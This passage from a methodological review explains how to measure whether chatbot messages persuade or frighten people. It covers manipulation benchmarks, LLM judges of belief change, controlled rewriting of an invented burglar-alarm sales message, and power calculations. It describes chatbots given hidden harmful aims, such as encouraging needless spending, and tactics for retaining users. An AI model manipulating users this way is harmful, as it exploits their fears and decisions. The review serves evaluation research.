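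The yes/no ratios are larger partly because they compare all comments above a cutoff with all those below it, while the other column compares comments one standard deviation apart. The cutoff also discards information. It separates comments that score 0.49 and 0.51, which are nearly identical, but groups 0.51 with 0.90. Many persuasive comments had middling scores, so no cutoff separates them cleanly from the rest.

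The result for surprise reverses when a graded score replaces a yes/no label. Nabhani and colleagues suggest that some surprise helps but that more of it disrupts the reader's engagement, which a yes/no label cannot show. That may be right, but their graded analysis fits a single slope, so it cannot show a rise followed by a fall either. Overlap between features could also explain the reversal. If comments that arouse curiosity also tend to be surprising, a graded curiosity score would account for more of that overlap than a yes/no label would, and could leave surprise with a negative slope. Comparing comments with low, medium and high surprise would help separate the two explanations.

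None of these figures shows that adding a story to a comment makes it more persuasive. Half of the comments in the forum had fewer than 60 words, and many may have been jokes or follow-up questions, so the story score could partly be identifying comments that seriously tried to change someone's mind. Two earlier studies of the same forum found weaker links between stories and deltas, and Gong and colleagues' engagement score, which relies on pronouns and similar cues, had the opposite relationship with deltas. A classifier trained on readers' ratings is probably a better measure of storytelling than a pronoun count, but its scores still need testing in experiments. People wrote all of these comments years before chatbots became common, so the data also cannot show how persuasive a language model's stories are.

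### Fear speech

In *From Emotion to Expression*, Shankaran, Lapesa and Wagner (2026) study threatening language in public debate. They define fear speech by three components: deliberate, strategic use of language; the portrayal of a group, institution or other target as a cultural, societal or existential threat; and the aim of evoking fear or concern to influence attitudes, actions or policy. The portrayal can be implicit. Fear speech often escapes moderation on social media because it looks more civil than hate speech.

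One of their examples shows how a single ordinary word can convey a threat. In "Refugees are going to destroy our country again," the word "again" presupposes that refugees have destroyed it before. A chatbot selling alarms could do the same with "Fit an alarm before he comes back," which has no emotional words but implies that a burglar has already visited.

The plain-scene message would not meet the definition, because a burglar threatens one household, not a society. A classifier trained on fear speech might miss it. Shankaran and colleagues found 37 datasets that could support research on fear speech, most commonly about immigration and politics. Only 21 had a working link, and only 13 came with annotation guidelines. Of the 33 hand-labelled datasets, 22 included a measure of how well the labellers agreed. An evaluator could reuse labels such as "appeal to fear" from the propaganda datasets,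 but would first have to check that they work on sales messages.

### Counting manipulative tactics

Several recent benchmarks use LLM judges to measure the cue rate. *CogManip* (2026) covers 15 strategies and 13 models in multi-turn conversations, and finds that the risks vary widely between scenarios and strategies. Human experts validated its judge, but the researchers acknowledge that the judge may miss subtle or unfamiliar tactics.

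*DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues) tested nearly 40 models with 2,088 prompts and had three LLM judges vote on each response. The average rate of manipulative responses was 28.2% in Chinese and 28.9% in English. But tactics for retaining users appeared in more than 70% of the relevant responses, while the model presented itself as human-like in fewer than 5%. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on how many prompts of each type a benchmark includes, and is weak evidence of how often users would meet these tactics in ordinary conversations.

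The definitions can also depend on things a judge can't see. The tactics in *The Hidden Puppet Master* include fear and the "singular vivid case", a specific, emotional story told to persuade. The paper defines the fear tactic as highlighting danger to cause fear that *biases* decisions. A judge can find the danger in the alarm scene but can't observe whether it biased the mother's decision.

### Testing judges against belief change

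*The Hidden Puppet Master* is also one of the few studies to compare judges' scores with effects on real people. Its participants chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. In some conversations the chatbot had a hidden aim, either harmful (such as encouraging unnecessary spending) or beneficial (such as pointing out cheaper options). Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

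The researchers had GPT-4o score every conversation using prompts from four existing frameworks for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion. They then compared the scores with the size of each person's belief change, regardless of its direction. A simple rating of overall persuasiveness from 1 to 5 had the strongest rank correlation, at 0.137, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in ranks. The correlation was 0.039 for a detector designed for courtroom arguments and −0.022 for one designed for film dialogue, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

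The detectors may still do their original job of identifying tactics. Two features of the test may also have lowered the correlations. GPT-4o judged conversations in which it had been the persuader, and a model may be poor at noticing its own tactics. People also rarely give exactly the same answer twice on a 100-point scale, and a measure that ignores direction counts this random variation as belief change.

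Asking models to predict the change directly worked better. Four models received the conversation, the statement and the person's initial rating, and predicted the final rating. The actual average change was 3.3 points.

| Model | Correlation with actual change | Error in points | Average predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.460 | 20.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.436 | 21.9 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.409 | 21.3 | 5.5 |
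| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.384 | 21.3 | 3.2 |

Comparing these correlations directly with 0.137 would be misleading, because the models seem to have been predicting the direction of the change as well as its size. The paper describes the target as the size of the change here too, but an average of 3.3 with a standard deviation of about 22 makes sense only if rises and falls cancelled out. The persuasiveness rating had a correlation of just 0.095 with change when direction was included, so the direct predictions were still much more accurate.

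However, the models were also given each person's initial rating, which the detection prompts did not use. Someone who starts at 95 can rise by only five points but can fall much further, and people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the second time. A model could use these patterns to make predictions without understanding the conversation. Comparing its predictions with those of a formula that uses only the initial rating would show how much it learned from the text.

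The errors are also too large for judging individual conversations. Predicting the average change of 3.3 points for every participant would give an error of about 22 points. GPT-4o's error was roughly two points lower than that, and Llama's was hardly lower at all. Adding the participants' personality scores and demographics made little difference for most of the models.

Language models erred in different directions when predicting how much people's beliefs change, although according to the paper's abstract they systematically underestimate it. In the paper's table, GPT-4o predicted too small an average change, Gemini and Llama predicted too large a one, and DeepSeek was almost exactly right. With the participants' personal details added, GPT-4o and DeepSeek both predicted too small a change, while Gemini and Llama still predicted too large a one. An evaluator therefore cannot correct for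 the bias by adjusting every judge in the same direction.

Predictions were least accurate, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.34, when the chatbot used personal information for a beneficial aim. GPT-4o did best, at 0.54, when the chatbot used personal information for a harmful aim. The researchers suggest that overt persuasion is easier to predict. If so, judges may be least reliable on subtle messages like the plain scene, though the experiment did not vary subtlety separately from the chatbot's aim.

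All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may predict belief change better. To test this, researchers would need new conversations with real people.

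## Separating the situation from the wording by controlled rewriting

Scoring a text, whether with a word list or a language model, does not show which part of it influenced a reader. ChangeMyView comments that told more of a story earned more deltas, but they may also have differed from other comments in many other ways. An evaluator can test each feature's effect by writing several versions of one message, changing one feature at a time, and randomly assigning readers to versions.

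### Two features, four messages

The four alarm messages form a small experiment of this kind. They cross emotional wording (low or high) with a described situation (absent or present), so each combination occurs once. Each reader sees one message and then answers a question, such as how likely she is to sign up, from 0 to 100. Suppose the average answers are these invented figures:

| | Low emotional wording | High emotional wording |
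|---|---|---|
| No scene | 20 (bare) | 22 (emotional-word) |
| Scene | 28 (plain-scene) | 34 (combined) |

A regression equation separates the two features:

*Y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*W* + *b*₂*S* + *b*₃(*W* × *S*) + *e*

*Y* is one reader's answer. *W* is 1 if her message has emotional words and 0 if it doesn't, and *S* is 1 if it has a scene and 0 if it doesn't. The other terms are:

- *b*₀ is the average answer to the bare message, which is 20.
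- *b*₁ is what emotional words add when there is no scene, which is 2.
- *b*₂ is what the scene adds when there are no emotional words, which is 8.
- *b*₃ is the interaction. Emotional words add 6 points when there is a scene and 2 when there isn't, so the interaction is 4.
- *e* is everything else that affects this reader's answer, such as a burglary last year.

The term *b*₂ is the effect of the situation without emotional words, whereas a main effect averages over both levels of the other feature. The situation adds 8 points without emotional words and 12 with them, so its main effect is 10. The main effect of wording is 4. Coding *W* and *S* as −½ and +½ instead of 0 and 1 makes *b*₁ and *b*₂ equal the main effects and leaves *b*₃ unchanged. Researchers who use 0 and 1 sometimes report *b*₁ as the overall effect of wording, which in this example would give 2 points instead of 4.

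### What else differs between the messages

Random assignment makes the groups of readers similar, but not the messages they read. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* that changing one feature of a text usually changes others, and that randomising readers does not remove those extra changes.

Length is the easiest difference to see, since the combined message is four words longer than the others. Readability can differ too. *Evaluating Theory-Driven Messaging to Overcome the Barriers to Meditation* describes a Spotify experiment that reached 1.33 million people. Its messages varied in word count and reading ease, which might explain some of the differences in their performance. The researchers could not adjust for either, because each condition had only one message, with one length and one reading-ease score.

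A more serious problem is that the two messages differ in how much useful information they contain. The plain-scene message reminds a mother that someone could come in by the back door and that she could not reach a phone downstairs, while the bare message contains nothing she could use. If the plain-scene message sells more alarms, the cause could be this information rather than fear. The scene could also reduce sales if readers find it far-fetched and trust the seller less.

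The emotional words in the combined message also change the situation slightly. A "frightened, helpless daughter" is presumably awake and knows that the man is there, whereas the daughter in the plain-scene message may be asleep, so part of the apparent effect of wording could come from this difference. A safer design would put the emotional words in a comment on the scene, such as "This is a terrifying thing to imagine," and add an equally long neutral comment to the plain version.

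### Changing one element

Smaller edits can show which part of a scene matters. The first edit in the table removes the emotional words from the combined message. The others start from the plain-scene message, keep its length at 53 words and add no emotional words.

| What changes | Original | Replacement | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Four emotional words | None | Whether emotional words add anything to the scene |
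| Event | "a man … He" | "your sister … She" | Whether the danger matters, beyond the story and its details |
| Victim | "your daughter's room" | "the spare room" | Whether the threat to the child matters |
| Control | "Your phone is downstairs on the table" | "Your phone is beside you in bed" | Whether being unable to call for help matters |
| Remedy | "send someone when an outside door opens at night" | "send you a printed guide to the control panel" | Whether the claim that the plan works matters |

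The version with the sister resembles Green and Brock's "Bubbles in the Mall", which replaced a murder with a clown. But a sister's visit gives little reason to buy an alarm, so sales could fall either because readers are less afraid or because the advice no longer fits the story.

A fifth message would help to separate the effect of the scene from the effect of the information in it. It could open: "Burglars sometimes enter a home at night through the back door. Some of them go upstairs, where children may be asleep. Many parents leave their phones on a lower floor at night." This opening is 32 words long, like the plain scene, and conveys similar facts, but has no individual characters or plot. If the fifth message sells as many alarms as the plain-scene message, the story itself probably adds little to sales.

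### Writing the versions with a model

A language model can produce hundreds of versions quickly, but it often changes too much. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked models to revise essays in line with human feedback and found large changes in their content and meaning. An instruction such as "make this less emotional" is especially risky, because the model could change the situation by deleting the man on the stairs instead of just deleting the word "terrifying".

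More specific instructions should help. *Style over Substance?* (2026), which studies how writing style affects language models that review research papers, builds each rewriting prompt from particular linguistic properties instead of naming a style. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) proposes an algorithm that defines the content to preserve and searches for changes only in the rest. For the alarm messages, a prompt could tell the model to keep every person, action, object and place in the same order and remove only words that name or intensify a feeling.

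Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, had GPT-4o raise or lower the emotion in English and German arguments while keeping the meaning. GPT-4o had up to five attempts to produce a rewrite that a classifier accepted. Crowdworkers then compared 50 rewrites with the originals and rated the similarity of their content 4.5 out of 5 on average, where 4 meant the same claims with minor differences in content.

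Other readers judged which of two arguments was more convincing. Chen and Eger always compared a rewrite with a different argument for the same side, to reduce the influence of readers' opinions about whether emotion *should* count. Changing the emotion left the ranking unchanged in about 54% to 62% of cases, depending on the source of the arguments. In political debates, emotion helped more often than it hurt, by about eight percentage points. In a set of German arguments on subjects such as health, law and finance, it hurt in 30% of cases and helped in 14%.

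These results do not separate the effect of wording from the effect of the situation described, because GPT-4o could have made an argument more emotional by adding emotional words or by making the events sound worse. Some changes in ranking may also be noise. Asking some readers to judge an unchanged pair again would show how often rankings change by chance.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, offer a way to cancel some of a model's unwanted edits. They studied reward models, which are programs that score chatbot responses during training. When GPT-4o rewrote a response to change its sentiment, it nearly always corrected the typos as well, so comparing the rewrite with the original mixed the two effects. Their solution is to rewrite twice. For the combined alarm message, it would work like this:

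1. Ask the model to remove the emotional words.
2. Ask it to put emotional words back into the result.
3. Compare the two rewrites with each other and ignore the original.

Both rewrites now have corrected typos, so the corrections cancel out. This works only if the model makes the same kinds of unwanted edits when adding emotional words as when removing them, and if those edits affect the outcome equally with and without emotional words. A model that pads a text when adding words and shortens it when removing them would break the first condition.

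Writing the texts by hand is slower but gives more control. *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a test of how fairly language models distribute money, uses hand-written appeals for help that differ only in the feature under study. Real fundraising appeals don't come in such matched sets. The benchmark averages results over 15 scenarios to reduce the influence of particular wording, but one author wrote all of them, so that author's habits could still affect the results.

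People who do not know the purpose of the experiment and are not readers in it should check the versions, whoever wrote them. Some raters can read one version each and rate its emotional wording, plausibility and ease of reading. Others can compare two versions side by side, in random order, and list every difference in who does what. The evaluator should decide beforehand how large a difference in plausibility is acceptable, because a small group of raters could easily miss a difference that matters. The evaluator can also use word counts and LLM judges to screen out bad rewrites before the raters see them. These checks do not measure how afraid the text makes readers.

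### Adjusting for differences statistically

Researchers have also developed methods for texts that were not written in matched pairs. In 2016, Christian Fong and Justin Grimmer showed 1,886 voters up to four biographies of political candidates each, from a set of 1,246 collected from Wikipedia. The voters rated each candidate from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Fong and Grimmer then used a statistical model to discover ten features of the biographies and related each feature to the ratings. In *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018), Egami, Fong and colleagues warn that discovering features this way can lead to overfitting, or mistaking chance patterns for real ones. An evaluator who searches chatbot messages for persuasive features should therefore test any discovery on new messages and new readers.

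Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, reanalysed the biographies to estimate the effect of a military background. Candidates with a military background could also differ in education, family and the length of their biographies, so comparing average ratings would be misleading. Their method has four steps:

1. An open-source language model writes each text or repeats an existing one word for word.
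2. The researchers save the model's internal representation of the text, which in this case is a list of 4,096 numbers.
3. A neural network condenses these numbers into a summary of the text's other features that helps predict readers' ratings.
4. The researchers compare texts with and without the feature, adjusting for this summary.

They estimated that a military background raised ratings by 4.9 points (95% interval 1.9 to 8.6). Two older methods gave estimates of −4.3 and 45.7 points on the same data, and 45.7 is too large to be believable on a 100-point scale. The comparison is harder because only 7% of the ratings concerned candidates with a military background. This disagreement is a good reason to match the texts in advance where possible.

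The method assumes separability, meaning that one can change the feature of interest without changing the other features that affect readers. The four alarm messages show that emotional wording can be separated reasonably well from a described scene. But a message cannot threaten the daughter without mentioning her, so the threat and the mention are not separable. Similarly, a scene has to contain events, so an evaluator should treat the events as part of the scene rather than adjust for them.

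Adjusting for too much of the text is also a problem, because a detailed numerical summary of the plain-scene message would encode the presence of a scene, leaving no comparable message without one. A cruder summary could miss differences that matter. Feldman and colleagues address this by removing information about the feature from the summary before adjusting for the summary.

Imai and Nakamura note that using a language model to write the texts does not by itself prevent bias, because a model has learned which ideas usually occur together. As a check, they suggest changing only the feature of interest in existing texts, collecting new ratings and seeing whether the estimate stays the same. Researchers can therefore use controlled rewriting to test the statistical methods as well as to replace them.

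The two approaches can also answer different questions. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) distinguishes a feature's natural effect, which includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies it, from its isolated effect. In ordinary sales messages, the word "terrifying" may often come with a frightening scene, so its natural effect includes some of the scene's effect. The isolated effect is the average of *Y*(1, *r*) − *Y*(0, *r*), where 1 and 0 mean with and without the feature, *r* is the rest of the text, and both terms are averaged over the same mix of *r*. The two-by-two design estimates isolated effects, but an evaluator who wants to know how emotional chatbot replies affect people in practice may prefer the natural effect.

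### How many readers

Effects of this kind are usually small. Tappin and Hewitt (2024) reviewed survey experiments, mostly on COVID-19, and estimated the effect of an average public health message at about 0.10 standard deviations (*Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response*).

Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if the effect is real. This requires an effect about 2.8 times its standard error. With *N* readers, a main effect compares one half of them with the other, so its standard error is 2/√*N* standard deviations. To detect a main effect of 0.10 standard deviations, the experiment needs (2.8 × 2/0.10)², or about 3,100 readers.

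The interaction is a difference between two differences, and each of its four averages comes from a quarter of the readers. Its standard error is therefore 4/√*N*, twice that of a main effect, so detecting an interaction of 0.10 takes about 12,500 readers, four times as many as a main effect of the same size. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, also assumes that an interaction is half the size of the main effect, which raises the number to about 50,000.

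The number of readers needed depends on the pattern of results, which *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* sorts into 12 types. Suppose the scene has a main effect of 0.10. If it adds 0.20 with emotional words and nothing without them, the interaction is 0.20 and 3,100 readers are enough to detect it. If it adds 0.15 with emotional words and 0.05 without them, the interaction is 0.10 and detecting it takes 12,500 readers.

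The effect of wording may be even harder to detect than that of the scene. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed 30 meta-analyses that compared two forms of a message. The table shows four of their results, with each correlation converted to standard deviations and to the number of readers needed to detect a main effect of that size.

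| Comparison | Correlation with persuasion | Standard deviations | Readers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More against less intense language | 0.018 | 0.04 | 24,200 |
| Narrative against non-narrative | 0.067 | 0.13 | 1,700 |
| More against less severe threat | 0.116 | 0.23 | 580 |
| Vivid against dull | 0.150 | 0.30 | 340 |

Vividness has a larger estimated effect here than in the older experiments, and a larger one than narrative. The estimate for intense language is too close to zero to tell whether there is an effect. An experiment with 3,100 readers could easily detect an effect of the scene and miss an effect of emotional wording. Researchers should report an interval for each effect, extending about 0.07 standard deviations either side of the estimate, instead of concluding that wording has no effect.

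Asking readers the same question before and after the message can reduce the number of readers needed. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first answer cuts that number by about half.

### How many messages

Those calculations assume that each message perfectly represents its type, but another writer's plain scene might be much more or less persuasive than the one about the man on the stairs. With one message per cell, the experiment cannot separate the effect of including a scene from the effect of that particular scene.

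Suppose the persuasiveness of independently written messages of the same type varies with a standard deviation of *τ* (tau). If the experiment divides *M* messages equally among the four cells, each main effect is the difference between the average of *M*/2 messages and the average of the other *M*/2. The choice of messages then adds a standard error of 2*τ*/√*M*. Because this error is independent of the error from sampling readers, the total standard error is √(4/*N* + 4*τ*²/*M*).

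Tappin and Hewitt's figures suggest plausible values for *τ*. Their best guess for health messages is 0.4 times the average effect, or 0.04. In three studies of political videos, the median was close to the average effect, which would make *τ* about 0.10. The table shows the chance of detecting a main effect of 0.10 with the same 3,100 readers.

| Messages in total | Added standard error, *τ* = 0.04 | Power | Added standard error, *τ* = 0.10 | Power |
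|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04 | 46% | 0.10 | 16% |
| 20 | 0.02 | 71% | 0.04 | 42% |
| 80 | 0.01 | 78% | 0.02 | 66% |

These figures assume that the evaluator already knows *τ*. An experiment with one message per cell cannot estimate *τ*, so it performs worse than these figures show.

Adding readers does not make up for having too few messages. If *τ* is 0.10, an experiment with four messages has at most a 17% chance of detecting the effect, even with unlimited readers. Reaching 80% power requires at least 32 messages, and with 80 messages it takes about 5,200 readers. The interaction is harder to detect because its added standard error is 4*τ*/√*M*. Detecting an interaction of 0.10 with 80% power would take at least 126 messages, however many people read them.

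*Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* makes the same general point about power. It also describes how research on the "risky shift" relied almost entirely on one set of test items, which later turned out to be highly unrepresentative.

Rewriting each message into all four versions cancels out differences between topics, such as alarms and car tyres. The effect of adding a scene can still vary from one set of four to another, and the same formula applies if *τ* stands for that variation. *The Messages Replication Factor* argues that researchers should treat their messages as a sample from a larger population even when they come in matched sets.

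*The Limits (and Strengths) of Single-Topic Experiments* (Clifford and Rainey, 2025) shows how testing only one topic can mislead researchers. In an experiment on how political parties influence opinion, the effect varied between topics by about 0.10 standard deviations. With 1,000 participants and one randomly chosen topic, a 95% interval would contain the typical effect only 72% of the time. With 3,000 participants, this falls to 51%, because the interval narrows around that one topic's effect. Variation can be much larger when whole experimental designs differ. In the studies that *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* examines, *τ* ranged from 0.14 to 0.78.

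Large message samples are practical. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports an experiment with 800 paragraphs and 7,996 readers. Each reader saw four of the paragraphs, each on a different political proposition, and one on an unrelated subject, so each of the 800 had about 40 readers. An alarm experiment could use a similar design, with sets of messages about alarms, tyres, insurance and other products. Each person would see no more than one message from a set, because someone who has just read about the man on the stairs might still be thinking of him when she reads a second alarm message.

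Simonsohn (2025) argues in *Stimulus Plots* that five to ten well-chosen examples can be more than enough to test whether an effect occurs for the proposed reason. The calculations above still apply to estimating the typical effect. He recommends plotting the result for each example separately. In one study of when people think it acceptable to reveal a secret, 20 pairs of stories showed a clear average difference between deliberate and accidental misdeeds, but nearly half showed no such difference. The largest difference came from a pair about a man who cut himself, either deliberately or while chopping vegetables. Simonsohn suspects that people wanted to get him help, not to punish him. If one set of sales messages produced most of the effect of adding a scene, the evaluator should reread that set to see whether the scene gave people useful new information.

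## Measuring what happens in the reader

Controlled rewriting can show that adding a scene makes people more likely to buy an alarm, but not whether fear, absorption or useful information was responsible. To find out, an evaluator has to measure the readers as well as the messages.

### Questionnaires about absorption

The most widely used measure is the Transportation Scale, which Green and Brock developed for their experiments with "Murder at the Mall". After a story, people rate 15 statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). Eleven, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it," fit any story. The other four are about how vividly the reader pictured particular characters, so researchers have to rewrite them for each story.

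In a sample of 274 students, the scale had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.76. Alpha measures how consistently people answer a set of items, and its maximum is 1. If the items vary by similar amounts, it depends on the number of items, *k*, and the average correlation between them, *r*:

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With 15 items, an alpha of 0.76 requires an average correlation between items of only about 0.17. The items are loosely related, and Green and Brock found that they formed three groups, one each for thinking, emotion and imagery. Alpha also can't show whether the items measure absorption or something else, such as how much people liked the story.

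Many researchers have shortened the scale, some to as few as three items, which makes their results hard to compare. Appel, Gnambs and colleagues therefore tested a standard six-item version in *The Transportation Scale*. Two items concern mental involvement and picturing oneself in the scene, two concern vivid images of the main characters, and the others concern emotion and wanting to know the ending. Its alpha ranged from 0.77 to 0.88 in their samples because they kept items that agree more closely. The short and long versions typically correlated at 0.94, partly because the long version contains the same six items. Their averages are not interchangeable. In an experiment with 301 adults, the average was 5.17 on the short version and 4.52 on the long one.

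The scale can miss a large change in a story. *Transportation and Need for Affect in Narrative Persuasion* (Appel and Richter, 2010) used two 421-word stories about organ donation. In one, a young man is reminded of the dangers of traffic, and in the other, a car kills him. Average scores on the six items were 3.32 and 3.60, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So even if the plain-scene message scored no higher than the bare message, the scene might still have affected readers.

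*Measuring narrative engagement* (Busselle and Bilandzic, 2009) divided absorption into four parts and measured each with three items. The table shows how each part related to attitudes that fit the story, among 413 US students who watched a television episode about traumatised firefighters and 211 who watched a film about friendship.

| Part | Example item | Correlation with story-related attitudes |
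|---|---|---|
| Understanding | "My understanding of the characters is unclear" (reverse-scored) | 0.01 to 0.10 |
| Attention | "I had a hard time keeping my mind on the program" (reverse-scored) | 0.10 to 0.18 |
| Presence | "the story world was closer to me than the real world" | 0.12 to 0.24 |
| Emotion | "I felt sorry for some of the characters in the program" | 0.27 to 0.46 |

The full 12-item scale correlated at 0.73 to 0.86 with the Transportation Scale, but the two share two items, which inflates the correlations. The main reason to use the 12-item scale is its separate scores. Busselle and Bilandzic point out that a change to a story could raise attention and lower emotion, and a single total might then show no effect.

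### Doubts about the scales

A scale allows fair comparisons only if it works the same way in each group. *Transportation into Audio-visual Narratives* (2021) tested this for the Transportation Scale by giving 125 people the same story as either text or film. The scale's items grouped differently in the two formats, and a second experiment with 498 people also failed to show that the scale works the same way in both. A higher score for a chatbot's spoken replies than for its written ones would therefore not by itself show that speech is more absorbing.

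Questionnaire scores may also not be comparable across languages. In *The dimensionality and cross-cultural invariance of narrative transportability*, Malecki, Green and colleagues (2026) tested a questionnaire on 8,814 people from 50 countries, who answered in 21 languages. It measured people's general tendency to become absorbed in stories, not their reaction to a particular one. The items formed the same four groups in every language, and each item was related to its group in a similar way. But people with the same underlying tendency did not give the same average answers in every language. Scores became partly comparable only after the researchers left out Indonesian, Malay, Korean and Thai and allowed three items to differ between the remaining languages. The Transportation Scale may not have the same problem, but an evaluator who compares a model's effects across countries should check.

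All these questionnaires also rely on memory. *Audience immersion*, which compares self-reports with behavioural and physiological measures, warns that people may remember the beginning and end of an experience better than the middle. People may also report their own absorption inaccurately, because part of being absorbed is not noticing it. Memory should matter little for a 53-word message but much more for a twenty-turn conversation in which the man on the stairs appears in the ninth turn.

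### Thoughts, fear and coping

In thought listing, people write down what went through their minds as they read, and coders sort the entries. Researchers studying arguments usually sort them into favourable, unfavourable and neutral thoughts, and treat the unfavourable ones as a sign of how much people argued back. This did not work for the story "Murder at the Mall" because students wrote comments such as "Horrifying" and "The sister will be emotionally scarred for life," which neither support nor oppose a claim about how often stabbings happen. Green and Brock therefore had readers circle passages that rang false.

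The method should work better for the alarm messages, which contain a claim and a recommendation. Coders who do not know which message a person read could count objections, such as "They haven't told me what it costs", separately from feelings and mental images. If readers of the plain-scene message raised fewer objections than readers who got the same facts without a story, that would be some evidence that the story discouraged criticism. A short list of objections means little by itself, because a reader who was convinced for good reasons may not have any.

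The Transportation Scale covers whether a story affected the reader emotionally, but pity or amusement would also raise that score, so fear needs a separate question. An evaluator can ask readers how afraid they felt while reading, then measure perceived threat and coping efficacy with a questionnaire such as the eight-statement version of Witte's.

Researchers should measure coping efficacy for each remedy, not just the one in the message. If readers think the $30 plan would work as well as the Premier plan but had not thought of it until asked, leaving it out may have made the message more persuasive. These questions have to come last because readers learn about the alternatives from them.

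### Measuring during the message

Moment-by-moment measures can show which part of a message affected people. In *Fluctuation in Pupil Size and Spontaneous Blinks Reflect Story Transportation*, people listened to either frightening or neutral excerpts from the same horror stories and continuously rated how aroused they felt. The researchers also recorded their pupil size and blinks, and gave them a short transportation scale after each excerpt. In a dissertation on emotional shifts during stories, Winkler had viewers give ratings as they watched a film.

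Another approach is to interrupt people with a signal and time their reaction, on the theory that an absorbed person responds more slowly. In *Audience immersion*, reaction times were most closely associated with emotional engagement, whereas a single question about immersion was more closely associated with attention and presence. The two methods are therefore not interchangeable.

A conversation has natural pauses, so an evaluator could ask for a quick rating after each of the chatbot's replies. But asking a mother how frightened she is may make her notice that the chatbot is frightening her. Some participants should have the conversation without being asked for ratings, so that the evaluator can check whether asking changes what people buy.

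### What a heartbeat can show

Bodily signals do not depend on memory, and people cannot easily fake them. Correa, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing donation behavior from psychophysiological indices of narrative experience*, used them to study whether a story leads to action. They recorded brain waves and heartbeats from 49 people who watched a video of a storyteller. In his story, a wealthy man attacks Mary, a cleaner, and Freight, a man with a mental disability, defends her. One version ends with the attacker in jail for three weeks. In the other, the attacker is hailed as a hero, Mary is deported and Freight goes to prison. Viewers could then give part of their pay for the study to charity.

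Seventeen people donated, 12 of the 26 who saw the fairer ending and 5 of the 23 who saw the other. A gap this large could still be due to chance with so few people. Everyone saw a version of the story, so the experiment also cannot show that the story increased donations.

Of the 12 bodily measures, ten showed no significant difference between donors and non-donors or between the two versions. One of the other two, a ratio of slow to fast rhythms in heart-rate variability, averaged 1.56 for donors and 2.5 for non-donors. If 12 independent measures were all unrelated to donating, the chance that at least one would still differ significantly between donors and non-donors is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

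In the most striking result, 19 combinations of the bodily measures explained 88% of the variation in how much people gave, after a standard adjustment for the number of predictors. But before that adjustment, 19 columns of random numbers would explain about 40% of the variation among 49 people, and the adjustment does not correct for a search for the best predictors. Two other results suggest that 88% is too high. Adding personality and reactions to the story lowered the figure to 41%, although extra information should not make donations harder to explain. Among donors alone, the bodily measures explained 36%. Correa and colleagues call for a larger replication, and two of them own shares in the company that makes the headset.

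The heart-rate result is also hard to interpret. Correa and colleagues suggest that non-donors may have been more stressed and so made worse decisions, or that they may have used up their self-control by concentrating on the story. The signal fits both explanations, and the study did not include a transportation scale, which might have helped tell them apart.

Green and Appel warn against this kind of reverse inference, in which researchers conclude that a mental process occurred because they observed a signal that can accompany it. Suppose the alarm scene frightens a quarter of readers, and heart rate rises in 80% of them. If it also rises in 40% of the others, perhaps because they are curious or annoyed, then half of all readers have a raised heart rate (20% frightened, 30% not), and only two in five of those are frightened.

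Bodily signals and self-reports can point in opposite directions. In *Engagement in video and audio narratives*, Richardson, Griffin and colleagues (2020) found that people reported more involvement with video scenes but had higher heart rates and more electrical activity in the skin when they listened to audio. The researchers, some of whom worked for the audiobook company Audible, concluded that audio was more engaging. The higher readings could also mean that listening takes more effort.

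### Beliefs, choices and later regrets

None of these measures shows that a message persuaded anyone, so an evaluator also has to compare beliefs or choices between groups. It helps to measure a belief that the message should not affect. Busselle and Bilandzic found that people who were more engaged in the firefighter episode had stronger views on helping disaster victims but not on homelessness, so it is less likely that engaged viewers simply agreed with everything.

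Beliefs and behaviour can diverge, so readers should also make a choice that costs them money, which makes it harder to answer just to be polite. Correa and colleagues deducted donations from participants' pay. An experiment on alarm could give participants a small budget and let them spend it on one of two plans or keep it.

An immediate measurement can miss effects that fade or grow. Appel and Richter reported in 2007 that the persuasive effects of fictional stories increased over time. Green and Appel note that people may also keep thinking about a story after it ends. A mother could sign up while picturing the man on the stairs and regret it a week later when she sees a competitor's price, or she could dismiss the message and start worrying that night. A follow-up after two weeks should therefore repeat the original questions and ask whether people still stand by their choice. If the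 chatbot gave false information, correcting it straight away protects participants but changes the follow-up results.

### Why mediation analysis is not proof

Researchers often use mediation analysis to test whether a state such as absorption explains a message's effect. In the invented results for the four alarm messages, adding a scene without emotional words raised readers' likelihood of signing up by 8 points out of 100. Suppose it also raised absorption by 1.5 points on a seven-point scale. Call this *a*. Suppose that, among people who read the same message, each additional point of absorption goes with 4 more points of likelihood. Call this *b*. The analysis then divides the total effect:

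- The indirect effect, through absorption, is *a* × *b* = 1.5 × 4 = 6 points.
- The direct effect, through everything else, is 8 − 6 = 2 points.

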